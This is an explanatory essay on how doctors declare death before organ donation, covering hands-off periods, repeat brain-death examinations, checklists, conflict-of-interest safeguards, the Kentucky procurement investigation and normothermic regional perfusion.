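The result supports a five-minute wait, with a margin of 40 seconds. No heart restarted after five minutes in the 432 patients with the full half hour of recording, but this doesn't show that the risk is zero. If the true rate were 0.85%, the chance of seeing no late restart in 432 patients would be (1 − 0.0085)⁴³², or about 2.5%. The study can therefore rule out rates above 0.85% with reasonable confidence, but not lower ones.

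Shorter waits look worse. The 67 patients had 77 restarts, because some hearts stopped and started more than once. Twenty-two restarts came after more than two minutes without a pulse, so a two-minute hands-off period, which some American hospitals may still use, would already have ended. At least 43 came after more than 90 seconds, so Denver's 75-second wait would have ended before those too. Infants' hearts may behave differently from those of adults with an average age in the sixties, but nobody in Denver had data showing that infants' hearts were less likely to restart.

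The study's evidence is weakest for organ donors, the patients who matter most here. Under the usual donation protocols, staff removed donors' monitors after five minutes, so a later restart would not have been recorded. Only 32 donors had usable recordings. Two of their hearts restarted, one after 64 seconds and the other after 2 minutes 31 seconds.

It also shows that bedside staff missed most restarts. They reported 13, and the recordings confirmed five of those, out of the 67 that reviewers eventually found. Most of the others were probably too faint to feel or too brief to notice. A five-minute wait is only as reliable as the method used to detect a restart. The minimum standard from the Montreal meeting relied on feeling for a pulse, listening to the chest and taking blood pressure from outside the body, with a catheter in the artery optional.

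Whether a faint heartbeat at four minutes matters depends on what the wait is meant to establish. Shemie and Gardiner report that consciousness and measurable electrical activity in the brain disappear within 30 seconds of an abrupt stop in circulation, so a stray beat is very unlikely to wake the patient. But circulatory criteria require that circulation will not return by itself, so if a doctor declares death before such a beat, the declaration is false.

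Some doctors justify donation after circulatory death on the ground that the brain has stopped working for good. Kaffka genaamd Dengler and colleagues point out that the hands-off period should then last until the brain can no longer recover, and that there is little evidence about when this happens. The five-minute figure is about the heart and does not show that the brain is beyond recovery.

### A blip on the monitor

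The wait must also be continuous. *How Should Physicians Manage Organ Donation after the Circulatory Determination of Death* (Bernat and Robbins, 2018) comments on the case of Jenna, a 21-year-old with a severe head injury whose family wanted to donate her organs. The hospital allowed donation only if the heart stopped and stayed stopped for five minutes, all within an hour of removing the breathing tube.

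The monitor showed no electrical activity from 52 minutes 35 seconds, and someone began timing the five-minute wait. Just after the three-minute mark, a small blip appeared for less than a second. A nurse thought a bump against the table might have caused it. If the doctor ignored the blip, the wait would end at 57 minutes 35 seconds, in time for the surgeons. If it counted as a heartbeat, the wait would restart and end at least 35 seconds after the 60-minute deadline.

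Doctors are right to restart the clock in this way after a real heartbeat. The time without a pulse before a restart is no evidence of whether the heart will restart again, and seven of Dhanani's patients had more than one restart. If a heart beat once after 4 minutes 20 seconds and stopped again, a doctor who let the original five-minute timer run would declare death 40 seconds after the last beat.

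Bernat and Robbins think the blip should not have mattered, because the hospital was timing the wrong thing. Under a national consensus reached in 2005, the wait begins when the heart stops pumping blood, and electrical activity that moves no blood does not count as a return of circulation. Dhanani's recordings support this approach. The heart's last electrical beat typically came more than three and a half minutes after the last pulse, and in 7% of patients electrical activity continued for over half an hour. If doctors time the wait from the end of electrical activity, it will often start late or restart for no good reason, and these delays do not help them detect returning blood flow.

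They add that if the hospital did require electrical silence, the doctors should have observed for longer because of the doubt about the blip, despite the one-hour limit. Hospitals set that limit largely because a surgical team can't stand ready indefinitely, and the doctors could have asked the team to wait a few more minutes.

### Matching the wait to the error

The five-minute figure comes from patients who die after a planned withdrawal of life support. Hearts can restart later than that after a failed resuscitation attempt, and Dhanani and colleagues cite a longest reported gap of ten minutes. *Autoresuscitation (Lazarus phenomenon) after termination of cardiopulmonary resuscitation* collects 65 cases, published between 1982 and 2018, in which staff declared a patient dead and the circulation then returned. Eighteen of the patients recovered fully, which makes this a far more serious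 kind of error than missing a single weak heartbeat. Eighteen in 65 is not a survival rate, however, because doctors are more likely to write up a remarkable recovery than a brief return of circulation.

Resuscitation can itself delay the heartbeat's return. An electric shock, for example, may stop the heart temporarily, so a team that gives up right after an unsuccessful shock can mistake a pause for death. Some countries still allow organ donation after failed resuscitation. *Ethical Issues in Uncontrolled Donation After Circulatory Determination of Death* (Georgiou, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a review of the ethics literature, found broad agreement on a hands-off period of at least five to seven minutes, with continuous monitoring, after at least 20 to 30 minutes of resuscitation. The long resuscitation attempt should exclude many of the patients who could still recover. But seven minutes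 is shorter than the ten-minute gap on record, and Dhanani's results can't justify the shorter wait because none of the patients in that study received resuscitation at the end of life.

Some mistakes would also go undetected through any practical wait. Lewis and colleagues list conditions that mimic brain death, including botulism, some snake bites and severe Guillain–Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. Any of these can leave a patient unable to move, blink or breathe while the brain is still working. Guillain–Barré paralysis can last for weeks. A doctor who examined such a patient twice, a day apart, as the Harvard committee required, would find no change and become more confident, wrongly, that the patient was dead.

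To rule out mimics, the 2023 guideline requires doctors to identify a cause known to destroy the brain before they begin the evaluation, and brain imaging should fit that cause. Waiting helps with a sedative, which leaves the body at a roughly known rate, and with a stopped heart, which restarts within minutes if it restarts at all. In both cases, doctors know what would change if they were wrong, roughly when, and which instrument would detect it. Without that knowledge, a patient's unchanged condition after 24 hours is weak evidence that the first judgment was right.

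## Does a second examination catch mistakes?

A second doctor who repeats the examination can catch some mistakes that waiting would not reveal, such as a skipped test or an overlooked faint reflex. Countries disagree about whether a second doctor is necessary.

The 2023 American guideline requires only one examination for adults. According to MDedge's *New guidelines for determining brain death released*, a panel of 20 experts voted anonymously, in three rounds, on 85 recommendations. How strongly the panel agreed determined whether a recommendation became something doctors must do (grade A), should do (B) or may do (C). A second examination for adults was the only recommendation graded C. For children, the panel gave an A to requiring two examinations and two apnea tests, 12 hours apart. *Brain death*, a clinical overview, links the greater caution with children to differences in their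 bodies and a shortage of good studies.

Most countries require more than one doctor to declare brain death. Wahlster, Wijdicks and colleagues (2015), in *Brain death declaration*, surveyed one specialist in each of 91 countries. Of the 68 who described how many doctors their hospital required, seven said one, 40 said two and 21 said more. These answers are only a rough guide to the rules. The Canadian respondent answered "one", for example, but Westphal, Veiga and Franke (2019), in *Diagnosis of brain death in Brazil*, list Canada among the countries that use two.

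In Brazil, two doctors must each examine the patient. The examinations must be at least one hour apart for patients over two years old, 12 hours for younger children and 24 hours for babies under two months. Every patient also needs a test such as a recording of the brain's electrical activity or a scan of its blood flow. The United Kingdom requires two doctors too but sets no minimum interval, so the second examination can immediately follow the first.

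The British rule requires a second doctor but almost no delay. When the same doctor repeats an examination the next day, the patient's condition has had time to change, but a doctor who tests a reflex badly will probably do so again.

### The apnea test

The examination usually ends with the apnea test, which shows whether the brainstem still drives breathing. Rising carbon dioxide in the blood normally makes a person breathe, so doctors let it rise and watch for breaths.

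Merck Manuals' *Guidelines for Determining Brain Death/Death by Neurologic Criteria* describes how to test whether a patient can breathe without a ventilator. Staff supply pure oxygen for at least ten minutes and check that the patient's carbon dioxide is normal, usually 35 to 45 millimetres of mercury. They then disconnect the ventilator and feed oxygen through a thin tube in the airway, which keeps the blood oxygenated even if the patient doesn't breathe. If the patient has made no attempt to breathe by the time carbon dioxide has reached at least 60 and risen by at least 20, the result supports a declaration of death. The rise typically takes eight to ten minutes. If the patient breathes, doctors cannot declare death.

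The New York State Department of Health warns that a ventilator can respond to tiny pressure changes by delivering a breath, which an observer may mistake for the patient's own effort. Staff therefore have to disconnect the patient from the ventilator for the apnea test. Disconnection carries some risk for a patient who is still alive, and staff must stop the test if blood pressure or oxygen falls too far. Westphal and colleagues welcome Brazil's reduction from two apnea tests to one partly because it halves exposure to these risks.

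### No reversals among 1,311 patients

According to *Comparison of 1 vs 2 Brain Death Examinations on Time to Death* (Varelas, Rehman and colleagues, 2021), the American Academy of Neurology accepted a single examination for adults in 2010, before there was any data on whether one was enough. A large study appeared in January 2011.

*Second brain death examination may negatively affect organ donation* (Lustbader, O'Hara and colleagues, 2011) reviewed the records of 1,311 patients, 82 of them children, whom doctors at 100 New York hospitals had declared dead by neurologic criteria between June 2007 and the end of 2009. The state still recommended a six-hour interval between examinations, but the average was 19.2 hours. The interval was longer in smaller hospitals, and doctors carried out 26% fewer examinations at weekends, so many patients were probably waiting for a doctor to become available.

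No patient had regained brainstem function by the repeat examination, but the delay appeared to do harm. The hearts of 166 patients, roughly one in eight, stopped between the examinations or after the second one, which can make the organs unusable for transplant. As the gap between examinations grew, the share of families consenting to donation fell from 57% to 45%, and the share refusing rose from 23% to 36%.

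Varelas and colleagues found a similar delay at Henry Ford Hospital in Detroit, but less harm. Between 2006 and 2017, doctors there declared 122 patients dead after one examination and 144 after two examinations by different doctors. Declarations based on two examinations came 20.9 hours later on average. Consent rates were almost the same, at 73% after one examination and 72% after two, and no patient's heart stopped before the organs could be retrieved. After statistical adjustment, donors examined twice each provided about half an organ fewer for transplant, with a plausible range from almost no difference to almost one organ fewer.

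The fall in consent in New York may therefore have had another cause. Families reluctant to donate may ask for more time, and a hospital that struggles to find a second doctor may be worse at talking to families. Neither study assigned patients at random. At Henry Ford, 49% of the patients examined twice had had a cardiac arrest, compared with 4% of those examined once.

Both studies also measured the downsides of a second examination done many hours after the first, so they are weak evidence against the British rule, which doesn't require the second doctor to wait.

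### What zero out of 1,311 can prove

When a study has no cases of an event, such as late heart restarts in Dhanani's study, statisticians can use the "rule of three" to estimate how high the event's true rate could be. If the rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no events in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound of roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For the 1,311 patients in the New York study, the upper bound is about 0.23%, or one patient in 437.

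This bound offers little reassurance because the 1,311 patients were only those whom doctors finally declared dead, not everyone who had shown no reflexes at a first examination. The rules in force at the time, from the New York State Department of Health (2005), required two assessments of the brainstem reflexes and an apnea test for a diagnosis. A patient who showed a reflex at the second assessment did not meet the criteria, so doctors should not have declared that patient dead, and the patient would not have entered the sample.

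Suppose that 1,331 patients had appeared dead at a first examination and that the second examination found a reflex in 20 of them. Doctors would have stopped the process for those 20 and declared the other 1,311 dead. Researchers reviewing the declared deaths would still have counted no reversals, because the 20 patients whose mistakes were caught would not be in their data. The true reversal rate would have been 1.5%, more than six times the supposed upper bound.

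The sample could have included a reversal if a patient regained a reflex, lost it again and was declared dead by neurologic criteria some days later, with the earlier examination still on file. The sample may also have been less strictly selected than the state's rules imply. According to Varelas and colleagues, the hearts of 8% of the New York patients, or about 105 people, stopped between the two examinations. These patients are in the count, but unless staff restarted their hearts, nobody could have completed the second examination. Their cases are not evidence that a second examination would have found nothing.

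The 0.23% bound therefore doesn't apply to how often a second examination contradicts the first. To measure that, researchers would need to enrol every patient at the first examination and keep in the study any whose second examination gave a different result.

The Henry Ford patients who had only one examination avoid part of this problem, since no second examination filtered them. However, hospital policy required a blood-flow scan after a single examination, and all but one of the 122 had one. A patient whose scan showed blood reaching the brain would not have qualified for the declaration. Varelas and colleagues think their results are a reason to question the compulsory scan, but with only one unscanned patient they cannot show how a single examination performs alone. Even if the scans are ignored, zero reversals among 122 patients gives an upper bound of 3/122, or 2.5%, on the reversal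 rate.

They restrict their conclusion to patients with catastrophic injuries such as a large haemorrhage, and leave the question open for patients whose brains lost oxygen. Only five of the patients examined once had suffered a cardiac arrest. The 2023 guideline extends the single examination to patients whose brains lost oxygen, relying on the 24-hour wait beforehand to exclude recovery.

An Italian study of a different repeated test has a more useful sample. *Suitability of electroencephalography in brain death determination* covers 428 cases at one hospital in which doctors recorded the brain's electrical activity twice, six hours apart. Activity never returned in the second recording. The researchers looked for procedures that doctors had stopped because the first recording showed activity and found none, so the sample seems to include procedures regardless of their outcome. If so, the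 rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.7% on how often activity returns. But the recordings measure activity in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and can miss a working brainstem.

### Why mistakes stay hidden

If doctors wrongly declare a patient dead, the patient usually dies soon afterwards, when staff switch off the ventilator or surgeons remove the organs. The outcome then looks the same as if the doctors had been right. *The intractable problems with brain death and possible solutions* therefore calls it circular to defend the tests by saying that nobody has recovered.

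Switching off the ventilator can reveal some mistaken declarations of death, because staff would probably notice if a patient breathed. At Henry Ford, none of the patients taken off the ventilator without donating organs took a breath. But a living patient under heavy sedation may not breathe either and would die within minutes as staff expected, so the mistake could go unnoticed.

Staff can discover other errors if the body stays on a ventilator. Donors stay on one while a surgical team assembles, and some other patients do because their families refuse to accept the declaration. According to Fitzsimmons and colleagues, New Jersey is the only state that exempts patients from neurologic criteria on religious grounds. Only a small minority of patients stay on a ventilator after being declared dead, and staff who believe a patient is dead have little reason to keep testing reflexes.

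*The intractable problems with brain death* nevertheless counts seven published cases in which some brainstem function returned. It argues that these cases should be taken seriously because doctors had tested the patients in ways compatible with current guidelines. The American Academy of Neurology has attributed such cases to inaccurate diagnosis. Fitzsimmons and colleagues add that the Academy long maintained that nobody had recovered function after a declaration under its criteria, but in 2023 conceded two false positives.

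What needs fixing depends largely on whether the guideline or the doctor was at fault. Whichever was at fault, seven cases are of little use for estimating how often false clearances happen, because nobody knows how many other patients stayed on support long enough for an error to show.

The same difficulty affects research on brain scans. Westphal and colleagues report that studies of one scan, CT angiography, could not show how often it wrongly indicates brain death, because every patient in them was brain dead.

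### How well doctors follow the steps

Since final outcomes reveal so few errors, researchers have looked at how doctors carry out the examination. The results are poor.

Greer, Wang and colleagues (2015) found that American hospitals' policies for declaring brain death still varied widely and did not fully match the American Academy of Neurology's 2010 standard. The Academy was still calling for a standardized approach when it announced its new guideline in 2023.

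Braksick, Robinson and colleagues (2019), in *Variability in reported physician practices for brain death determination*, surveyed doctors at three academic medical centres. According to a summary by Fitzsimmons and colleagues, about 85% of the doctors considered themselves competent to perform the examination, but only 25% described doing it as the Academy's guideline required. One in ten did not perform an apnea test. Twenty-eight percent said they would order another test to confirm death if the patient breathed during the apnea test, even though a breath shows that the patient is alive.

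The survey measured what doctors said they did, and some may have forgotten to mention a step that they always perform. Hocker and colleagues avoided that problem by having trainees in neurology and critical care examine a mannequin in a simulation. Fitzsimmons and colleagues report that only 39% of the trainees considered confounders such as drugs or alcohol. Only 22% checked for breathing before they began the apnea test. The mannequin breathed during the test, and only 44% noticed.

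Trainees may do better with a real patient and a senior colleague nearby. But in Wahlster's survey, a quarter of the respondents who answered the question said that their hospital let trainees declare death without a senior doctor.

The most direct evidence on double examinations comes from children's records. MDedge reported on a conference talk by Mudit Mathur, a children's intensive care specialist who had reviewed the charts of 142 organ donors in Southern California from 2000 to 2004. Paediatric guidelines at the time called for two examinations at separate times, each covering 14 items, including the cause of the coma, the pupils' response to light, body temperature and the apnea test.

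The charts recorded a median of six of the 14 items. Only one child's chart recorded all 14 at both examinations, and doctors waited the correct interval between examinations in 12% of cases. The charts were no more complete when a paediatric intensive care specialist took part.

The second examination did not make up for gaps in the first. The charts recorded more than ten items for eight first examinations, but for only three second examinations. Nobody reading the charts could have confirmed that the examinations were adequate. However, doctors may have performed tests that they did not write down, so the figures do not show that 141 children had an inadequate examination.

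California law already required two doctors to document an organ donor's death. But the law did not specify, as Mathur explained to the audience, what either doctor had to test or record, so two signatures were enough even if the doctors had done little to confirm the death.

### When two checkers share a mistake

The value of a second examiner depends on how often both examiners make the same mistake. If each misses a sign with probability *p*, and their errors are unrelated, both miss it with probability *p*², so two examiners who each miss one sign in ten would together miss one in a hundred.

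The trainees in Hocker's simulation did much worse than that, with about 56% missing the mannequin's breathing. Two of them working independently would both miss it about 31% of the time (0.56 × 0.56). A single examiner who missed one breathing patient in ten would be safer than that pair.

Real pairs of doctors are likely to do worse than the formula predicts because their errors are seldom independent. Both may read the same chart, which omits a sedative the patient was given, or may have learned the same faulty technique from the same teacher. A doctor who knows that a respected colleague has just found no reflexes may also look less carefully for them. AI models that check each other's work can likewise miss the same errors.

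Double-checks of drug doses can easily lose their independence. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook and colleagues, 2021) reports observations of nurses giving about 5,000 doses in a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a second nurse to check most of them. The second nurse checked independently in only about 1% of those cases. In more than 90%, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the answer to a dose calculation.

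The required checks were not clearly associated with fewer errors. Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check a dose that did not require it. Nurses may have asked for help when they had a doubt, which would give the colleague something specific to look for. But the study was observational, so the doses that nurses chose to check may have differed in other ways. The study also included too few independent checks to show whether they work.

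The rules for declaring death have the same ambiguity. The neurologist Eelco Wijdicks notes that many hospitals require two doctors without making clear whether the second should observe or repeat the full examination. An observer might notice a breath that the examiner missed, but would recognize an incorrectly tested reflex only if they knew the correct technique.

*Remarkable changes in the choice of timing to discuss organ donation* describes a much more demanding practice at one Dutch intensive care unit. Before 1998, two or more specialists from different departments customarily reviewed the patient's chart and test results, then examined the patient themselves. This came close to independent confirmation, since they could question the diagnosis as well as repeat the reflex tests. It also took a lot of time. The unit gradually gave up the practice, and the researchers found no record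 of it after 2002.

A different kind of test can provide a more independent check than another doctor. A blood-flow scan does not depend on whether the examiner touched the cornea firmly enough or watched the chest closely. But such tests can also be wrong. The New York State Department of Health warns that CT angiography commonly shows blood flow in patients who are brain dead, which would cause false blocks. It also warns that scans and recordings can appear to show brain death in patients with catastrophic damage who do not yet meet the clinical criteria, which could cause false clearances if doctors relied on them alone.

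### A second doctor or a checklist?

Many of the failures in these studies were omissions. Doctors did not consider sedatives, did not perform the apnea test or did not record what they had found. A checklist helps prevent omissions and takes little effort. Doctors can also use it at any hour, whereas a colleague may not be on duty until Monday.

American guidelines called for a standard checklist well before 2023, and the current guideline comes with a three-page checklist and a free app that guides the doctor through the process. Upstate Medical University's *guide to declaration of death by neurologic criteria* requires a "yes" beside every prerequisite on its form before the examination may start. When Mathur presented the Californian results, a doctor from Southampton called them "utterly shocking" and said that British doctors had used a checklist for years.

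A checklist cannot make an unskilled doctor notice a sign they would otherwise miss. A trainee who fails to notice that a mannequin is breathing will tick the box for "no breathing". Skill comes from training and practice. Wijdicks attributes poor examinations more to inexperience than to a doctor's specialty, and argues that hospitals should leave these examinations to doctors who perform them all the time.

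A Brazilian survey of 174 doctors supports this. *Update of the diagnostic criteria of brain death* reports that 45% had difficulty following the criteria. The figure was 64% among doctors who had started the procedure fewer than five times and 12% among those who had started it at least five times. Practice may not explain the whole difference, because the doctors rated their own difficulty and those who found the procedure hard may have avoided it.

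A doctor's confidence is a poor substitute for a test of skill. In the same survey, 51 doctors defined brain death incorrectly, and 16 of them gave themselves the highest rating for confidence in explaining it to a family. This is a reason for hospitals to decide who may perform the examination instead of letting doctors judge their own competence. Brazil now requires at least a year's experience with comatose patients and either ten previous diagnoses or a training course. The 2023 American guideline also expects specific education and demonstrated competence, according to *Determination of Brain Death/Death by Neurologic Criteria in Adults* (Cormier, Marinelli and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a quick reference guide for teaching.

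None of these studies compared one trained examiner using a checklist with two ordinary examiners. If a hospital could afford only one of these options, the trained examiner seems the better choice, because a second doctor who skips the same steps adds little beyond a signature. The case for dropping the second examiner is weaker than the New York figures suggest, because the study was poorly suited to detecting the mistakes a second examiner would have caught.

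A hospital with two trained doctors on duty can have both protections with little delay. The second doctor would do a full examination soon after the first, using a separate checklist and without seeing the first doctor's findings. Both could watch the same apnea test, so the patient would undergo it only once. A longer gap is easier to justify for young children and for patients who have had a cardiac arrest, because there is the least evidence for relying on one examination in these groups and the brain may still be changing.

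## Why are the doctors who declare death kept apart from the transplant team?

Training and a checklist help less when a doctor has a reason to want a particular answer. Transplant surgeons have a good reason to want a donor declared dead, because their patients need organs. Stein reports that more than 109,000 Americans are waiting for an organ and that about 12 people die each day because of the shortage. A surgeon whose patient is waiting nearby while the donor's liver deteriorates by the minute could, in good faith, mistake a sign of life for a reflex.

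The dead donor rule forbids taking vital organs from living patients. A living person may still give a kidney, because the donor survives. The rule requires that the patient be dead, so it doesn't protect patients if the person judging whether they are dead is biased.

A second rule therefore limits who may declare death. The Harvard committee suggested in 1968 that the doctors who declare a patient dead should have no part in any later transplant. The Uniform Anatomical Gift Act, a model law on donation that every state has adopted in some version, makes this separation a legal duty. Its 2006 revision bars both the doctor who attends the patient at death and the doctor who determines the time of death from taking part in removing or transplanting the organs.

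This ban is easy to check because the records show which doctors did what. But it doesn't cover the decision to end life support or the staff who arrange the donation. In a briefing paper on the pronouncement of death, a committee of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the American transplant system, cites the wider principle that nobody on the transplant team should have any role in pronouncing death or in deciding to withdraw treatment.

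### The decision that comes before the declaration

The wider principle matters most in donation after circulatory death. When doctors declare death by neurologic criteria, the declaration comes first and the later steps depend on it. In a circulatory donation, the patient is alive when planning starts, and dies because doctors saw no hope of a meaningful recovery and the family agreed to stop life support. If the doctors misjudged the chance of recovery, the declaration of death will probably still be correct, because withdrawing support has killed the patient. Keeping the declaring doctor apart from the transplant team does not guard against that earlier mistake.

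The number of people who donate this way rose from 943 in 2010 (12% of all deceased donors) to 7,283 in 2024 (43%), according to a briefing paper for the network's board (OPTN, 2026).

The traditional safeguard was to settle the decision to withdraw life support before discussing donation. In the United States, a regional non-profit body called an organ procurement organisation arranges donations. Under OPTN's older policy, its staff could not discuss donation with a family until they had confirmed that the family had chosen to withdraw life support. This order made families less likely to end treatment for the sake of donation, and gave them less reason to suspect the doctors of doing so. The Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance's *Sample DCD Content of Hospital Policy* (2025) recommends the same order "in most circumstances". It also advises hospitals never to combine their policy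 on declaring brain death with their policy on donation.

The procurement organisations endorse separation too. Guidelines from their trade association, AOPO (2025), leave the hospital's own team in full control of withdrawing life support, even when this happens in an operating room. They also discourage staff from preparing and draping the patient for surgery before doctors declare death. In a public statement, AOPO describes doctors' decisions about treatment and death as "completely separate" from donation.

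### The Kentucky investigation

In 2021, a Kentucky man who had taken an overdose showed signs of regaining consciousness while staff were preparing him for organ donation. Healthcare Dive reports that federal officials allege the procurement organisation, then called Kentucky Organ Donor Affiliates, pressed hospital staff to continue. The donation did not go ahead, and the man survived. The law that bars the doctor who declares death from taking part in the transplant did not protect him, because the pressure came before anyone needed to declare a death.

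The allegation came up at a congressional hearing on 11 September 2024. The Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that oversees OPTN, described what followed in a letter (HRSA, 2025). An OPTN committee asked the organisation for its records the day after the hearing. The organisation replied that the case involved circulatory death, not brain death, and sent none of the records. The committee closed the case on 24 September, 12 days after opening it.

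HRSA ordered OPTN to reopen the case and then to review the organisation's other cases. A special OPTN panel wrote a four-page report that found "no major concerns or patterns", although it had not finished reviewing 47 of the cases. The panel suggested small improvements, including one about staff approaching families too early. OPTN's board went further. It recommended that the organisation investigate why it had broken its own policies, including the five-minute observation rule, and let anyone stop a donation over a safety problem.

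HRSA meanwhile did its own review of the organisation's files on 351 patients from 2021 to 2024. In each case, someone had authorised donation but surgeons never took organs. HRSA found concerning features in 103 cases (29.3%). In 73 of those, the patient's neurological condition was at some point poorly suited to donation. At least 28 of the 351 patients had no time of cardiac death on file.

When HRSA's parent department, HHS, announced the findings in July 2025, it described these 28 patients as people who "may not have been deceased at the time organ procurement was initiated". In its letter, HRSA suggested only that they may have survived to leave hospital. Every circulatory donor is alive when preparations begin, so the announcement could give the impression that surgeons cut into 28 living people, which HRSA did not allege in the letter. HRSA did report that multiple patients showed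 pain or discomfort around the time of the planned procurement. Procurement staff had either failed to assess them properly under sedation or paralysis, or had recorded signs inconsistent with donation and carried on with the plan.

The 29.3% is also not the rate of problems among all the organisation's donations, because all 351 donations HRSA reviewed had stopped before completion. Some may have stopped only because the patient's heart kept beating for too long after staff withdrew support. The sample also could not include the worst error, a completed donation from someone who might have recovered.

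### How separation failed

HRSA's findings about drugs are the most useful for preventing further mistakes. The files of 98 patients contained evidence that opioids, amphetamines or cocaine had led to the brain injury, but the organisation had recorded drug intoxication as the mechanism of death in only 28 of the 351 cases. In 20 cases, someone failed to recognise that a patient who had taken drugs still had high neurological function.

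Doctors must rule out such confounders before they declare brain death, but HRSA points out that no equivalent standard existed for patients being considered for circulatory donation. Those patients were still alive, and some could still improve, but the rules gave them less protection against a misleading examination. HRSA ordered the organisation to have each patient's neurological function assessed at least every 12 hours, with a record of recent sedatives, and to ask the hospital's doctors whether illicit drugs might still be affecting the patient.

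Hospital doctors, not procurement staff, declare death, and nothing in HRSA's letter suggests that the Kentucky organisation broke that rule. But its staff influenced the process in other ways. They sometimes pre-empted the hospital team's concerns about the planned care, and it was often unclear who was responsible for what. They also approached relatives they believed were intoxicated or unable to understand the decision. The ratio of donations stopped before surgery to completed donations was higher at smaller and more rural hospitals. One plausible reason is that hospital staff who seldom see a donation defer to the visiting specialist about what is normal.

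The problem extended beyond Kentucky. Fierce Healthcare's *HHS highlights 'major' organ donor safety overhaul following procurement investigation* summarises a New York Times report in which surgeons cut into the chest of a woman whom doctors had declared dead and found that her heart was beating and she was breathing. Fifty-five medical workers in 19 states told the newspaper that they had witnessed at least one disturbing case. Reporters look for such cases, so these accounts cannot show how common the cases are.

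The Times also asked whether federal pressure to supply more organs had weakened safety. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which certifies procurement organisations, had spent years introducing tougher benchmarks for donation and transplantation. An organisation that could lose its certification for arranging too few donations has a reason to keep pursuing a doubtful case, even if none of its staff will ever meet the recipient.

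The reviewers had interests too. OPTN's members include the procurement organisations and transplant hospitals that it oversees, which may help explain why its committee closed the first case without seeing the records. HHS is not neutral either, since it used its announcement of the findings to criticise the previous administration.

The Kentucky organisation, which became Network for Hope after a merger, had already complained that the 2024 hearing misrepresented the overdose case. In August 2026, HHS began decertifying it, after a CMS review in May found continuing problems with donor evaluations and the handling of adverse events. Network for Hope strongly disagreed and planned to appeal. Competitors cannot take over its territory until any appeal ends. AOPO supports removing organisations that fail federal standards, but urged HHS to explain publicly what evidence it had relied on.

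### Talking to families earlier

While regulators were tightening the rules on procurement organisations, OPTN relaxed its rule on when procurement staff can raise donation. The agenda for its board meeting of 20 August 2026 includes a vote on a new policy for donation after circulatory death (OPTN, 2026), and HRSA's *OPTN Board Approves Policy Changes for Donation after Circulatory Death* announces the approval. Procurement staff can now raise donation once the hospital confirms that end-of-life discussions have begun, instead of waiting until the family has chosen to withdraw life support.

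The argument for the change is that the old order was hard on families. Donation can alter when and where a patient dies, so a family that hears about it last may have to change its plans within hours. Kusterbeck describes a family who had chosen hospice care and arrived the next day to withdraw treatment, not knowing that a procurement organisation would be there to tell them the patient was a registered donor. With more notice, such a family can ask questions and decide what it wants. The new policy also requires staff to explain more, including what care the patient will receive if they do not die in time for donation.

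The objection is that donation can now become a reason to end treatment. Parents who are unsure whether to give a child another week may find it easier to stop if they know that other children could benefit. The policy states that donation "should not" influence the decision to withdraw support, but OPTN has no good way to tell when it has. It asked the public how to identify undue influence and received little useful advice. According to the minutes of an OPTN (2025) working group, members also rejected wording that the decision to donate should be separate from the decision to withdraw support, because they feared it would imply that a set amount of time had to pass between the two.

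An inspector could check the old rule against the times in a patient's notes, but influence leaves no such record. Federal guidance from March 2026 partly fills this gap (CMS, 2026). It requires hospitals to provide full treatment regardless of any possible donation, and forbids procurement organisations to influence when life support is withdrawn or death is declared. Inspectors must cite violations even if the organisation has since corrected them. According to Crowell & Moring's *New Federal Guidance for Organ Procurement*, the guidance also calls for hospital policies on sedation during withdrawal, in response to public concern that sedatives could affect the judgment that a patient is dead or dying.

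Earlier conversations probably help many families. The risk would be smaller if the hospital's doctors had to record their view of the patient's chances before anyone mentioned donation. An inspector could also check that they had done so.

### Restarting the blood supply

The conflict of interest can also return after the declaration of death. In normothermic regional perfusion (NRP), doctors wait until a patient's circulation has stopped and another doctor has declared death, then connect the body to a pump. The pump restores blood flow to organs such as the heart, liver and kidneys, which keeps them from deteriorating. Surgeons clamp the vessels that supply the head to keep the blood out of the brain.

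The clamps may not always keep blood out of the brain. After retrieval teams reported signs that blood had reached donors' brains, OPTN's president sent members a safety notice, which HRSA's *Update on Normothermic Regional Perfusion* repeats and refines. On 6 November 2026, OPTN's board approved the first national policy on the procedure, to take effect on 6 December. Surgeons should now also cut openings in the vessels above the clamps, so that any blood leaking past them drains away before it reaches the brain. The policy recommends against giving donors paralysing drugs, because paralysis could hide a movement.

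Supporters argue that NRP provides more organs in better condition. Raymond Lynch, who directs transplantation at HRSA, told Stein that the procedure is safe if teams do it properly and that the second safeguard is a backup if the first fails. AOPO's *Normothermic Regional Perfusion* (2026) stresses that NRP starts only after the patient's own medical team has independently determined death.

Claire Morgan, a transplant surgeon who has seen signs of life in donors when blood reached the brain, doubts that the policy adds much protection. Critics point out that most surgeons already both clamp and vent the vessels. Evidence could settle how much protection the policy adds, for example if teams monitored blood flow to the brain in every case and published the results. Morgan also opposed adopting the first phase as an emergency measure, before the public could comment.

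The bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross objects to the procedure even when the clamps hold. The patient was declared dead because circulation had permanently stopped, and NRP restores it, so Ross argues that surgeons are taking organs from someone who is no longer dead. A defender can reply that only circulation to the brain matters, which is close to the condition that Dalle Ave and Bernat set for donors. But that changes the definition of death from loss of circulation to loss of circulation in the brain, and the new policy does not settle whether doctors may make that change.

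NRP also weakens the separation of interests. An independent doctor declares the death, but according to NRP's defenders, the patient stays dead only if blood never returns to the brain. Keeping blood from the brain depends on the skill of the team there to collect the organs.

### Who may clear, and who may stop

Morgan was the first to report these cases to HRSA. A rule that bars transplant surgeons from declaring death should still let them raise concerns, because they are sometimes the first to see that something is wrong.

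The main reform to come out of the Kentucky investigation reflects this. Separation restricts who may clear an irreversible step, whereas the new OPTN policy widens who may stop one. Any participant can request a pause, from the authorisation of donation until surgeons clamp the donor's main artery to remove the organs. Participants include nurses, transplant surgeons, procurement staff, outside contractors, the family's decision-maker and the patient, who may be conscious. As OPTN's committee designed it, the request itself suspends the donation and the search for recipients. Kentucky has also given staff the authority to pause a donation under state law. (The OPTN policy also sets a minimum hands-off period of five minutes.)

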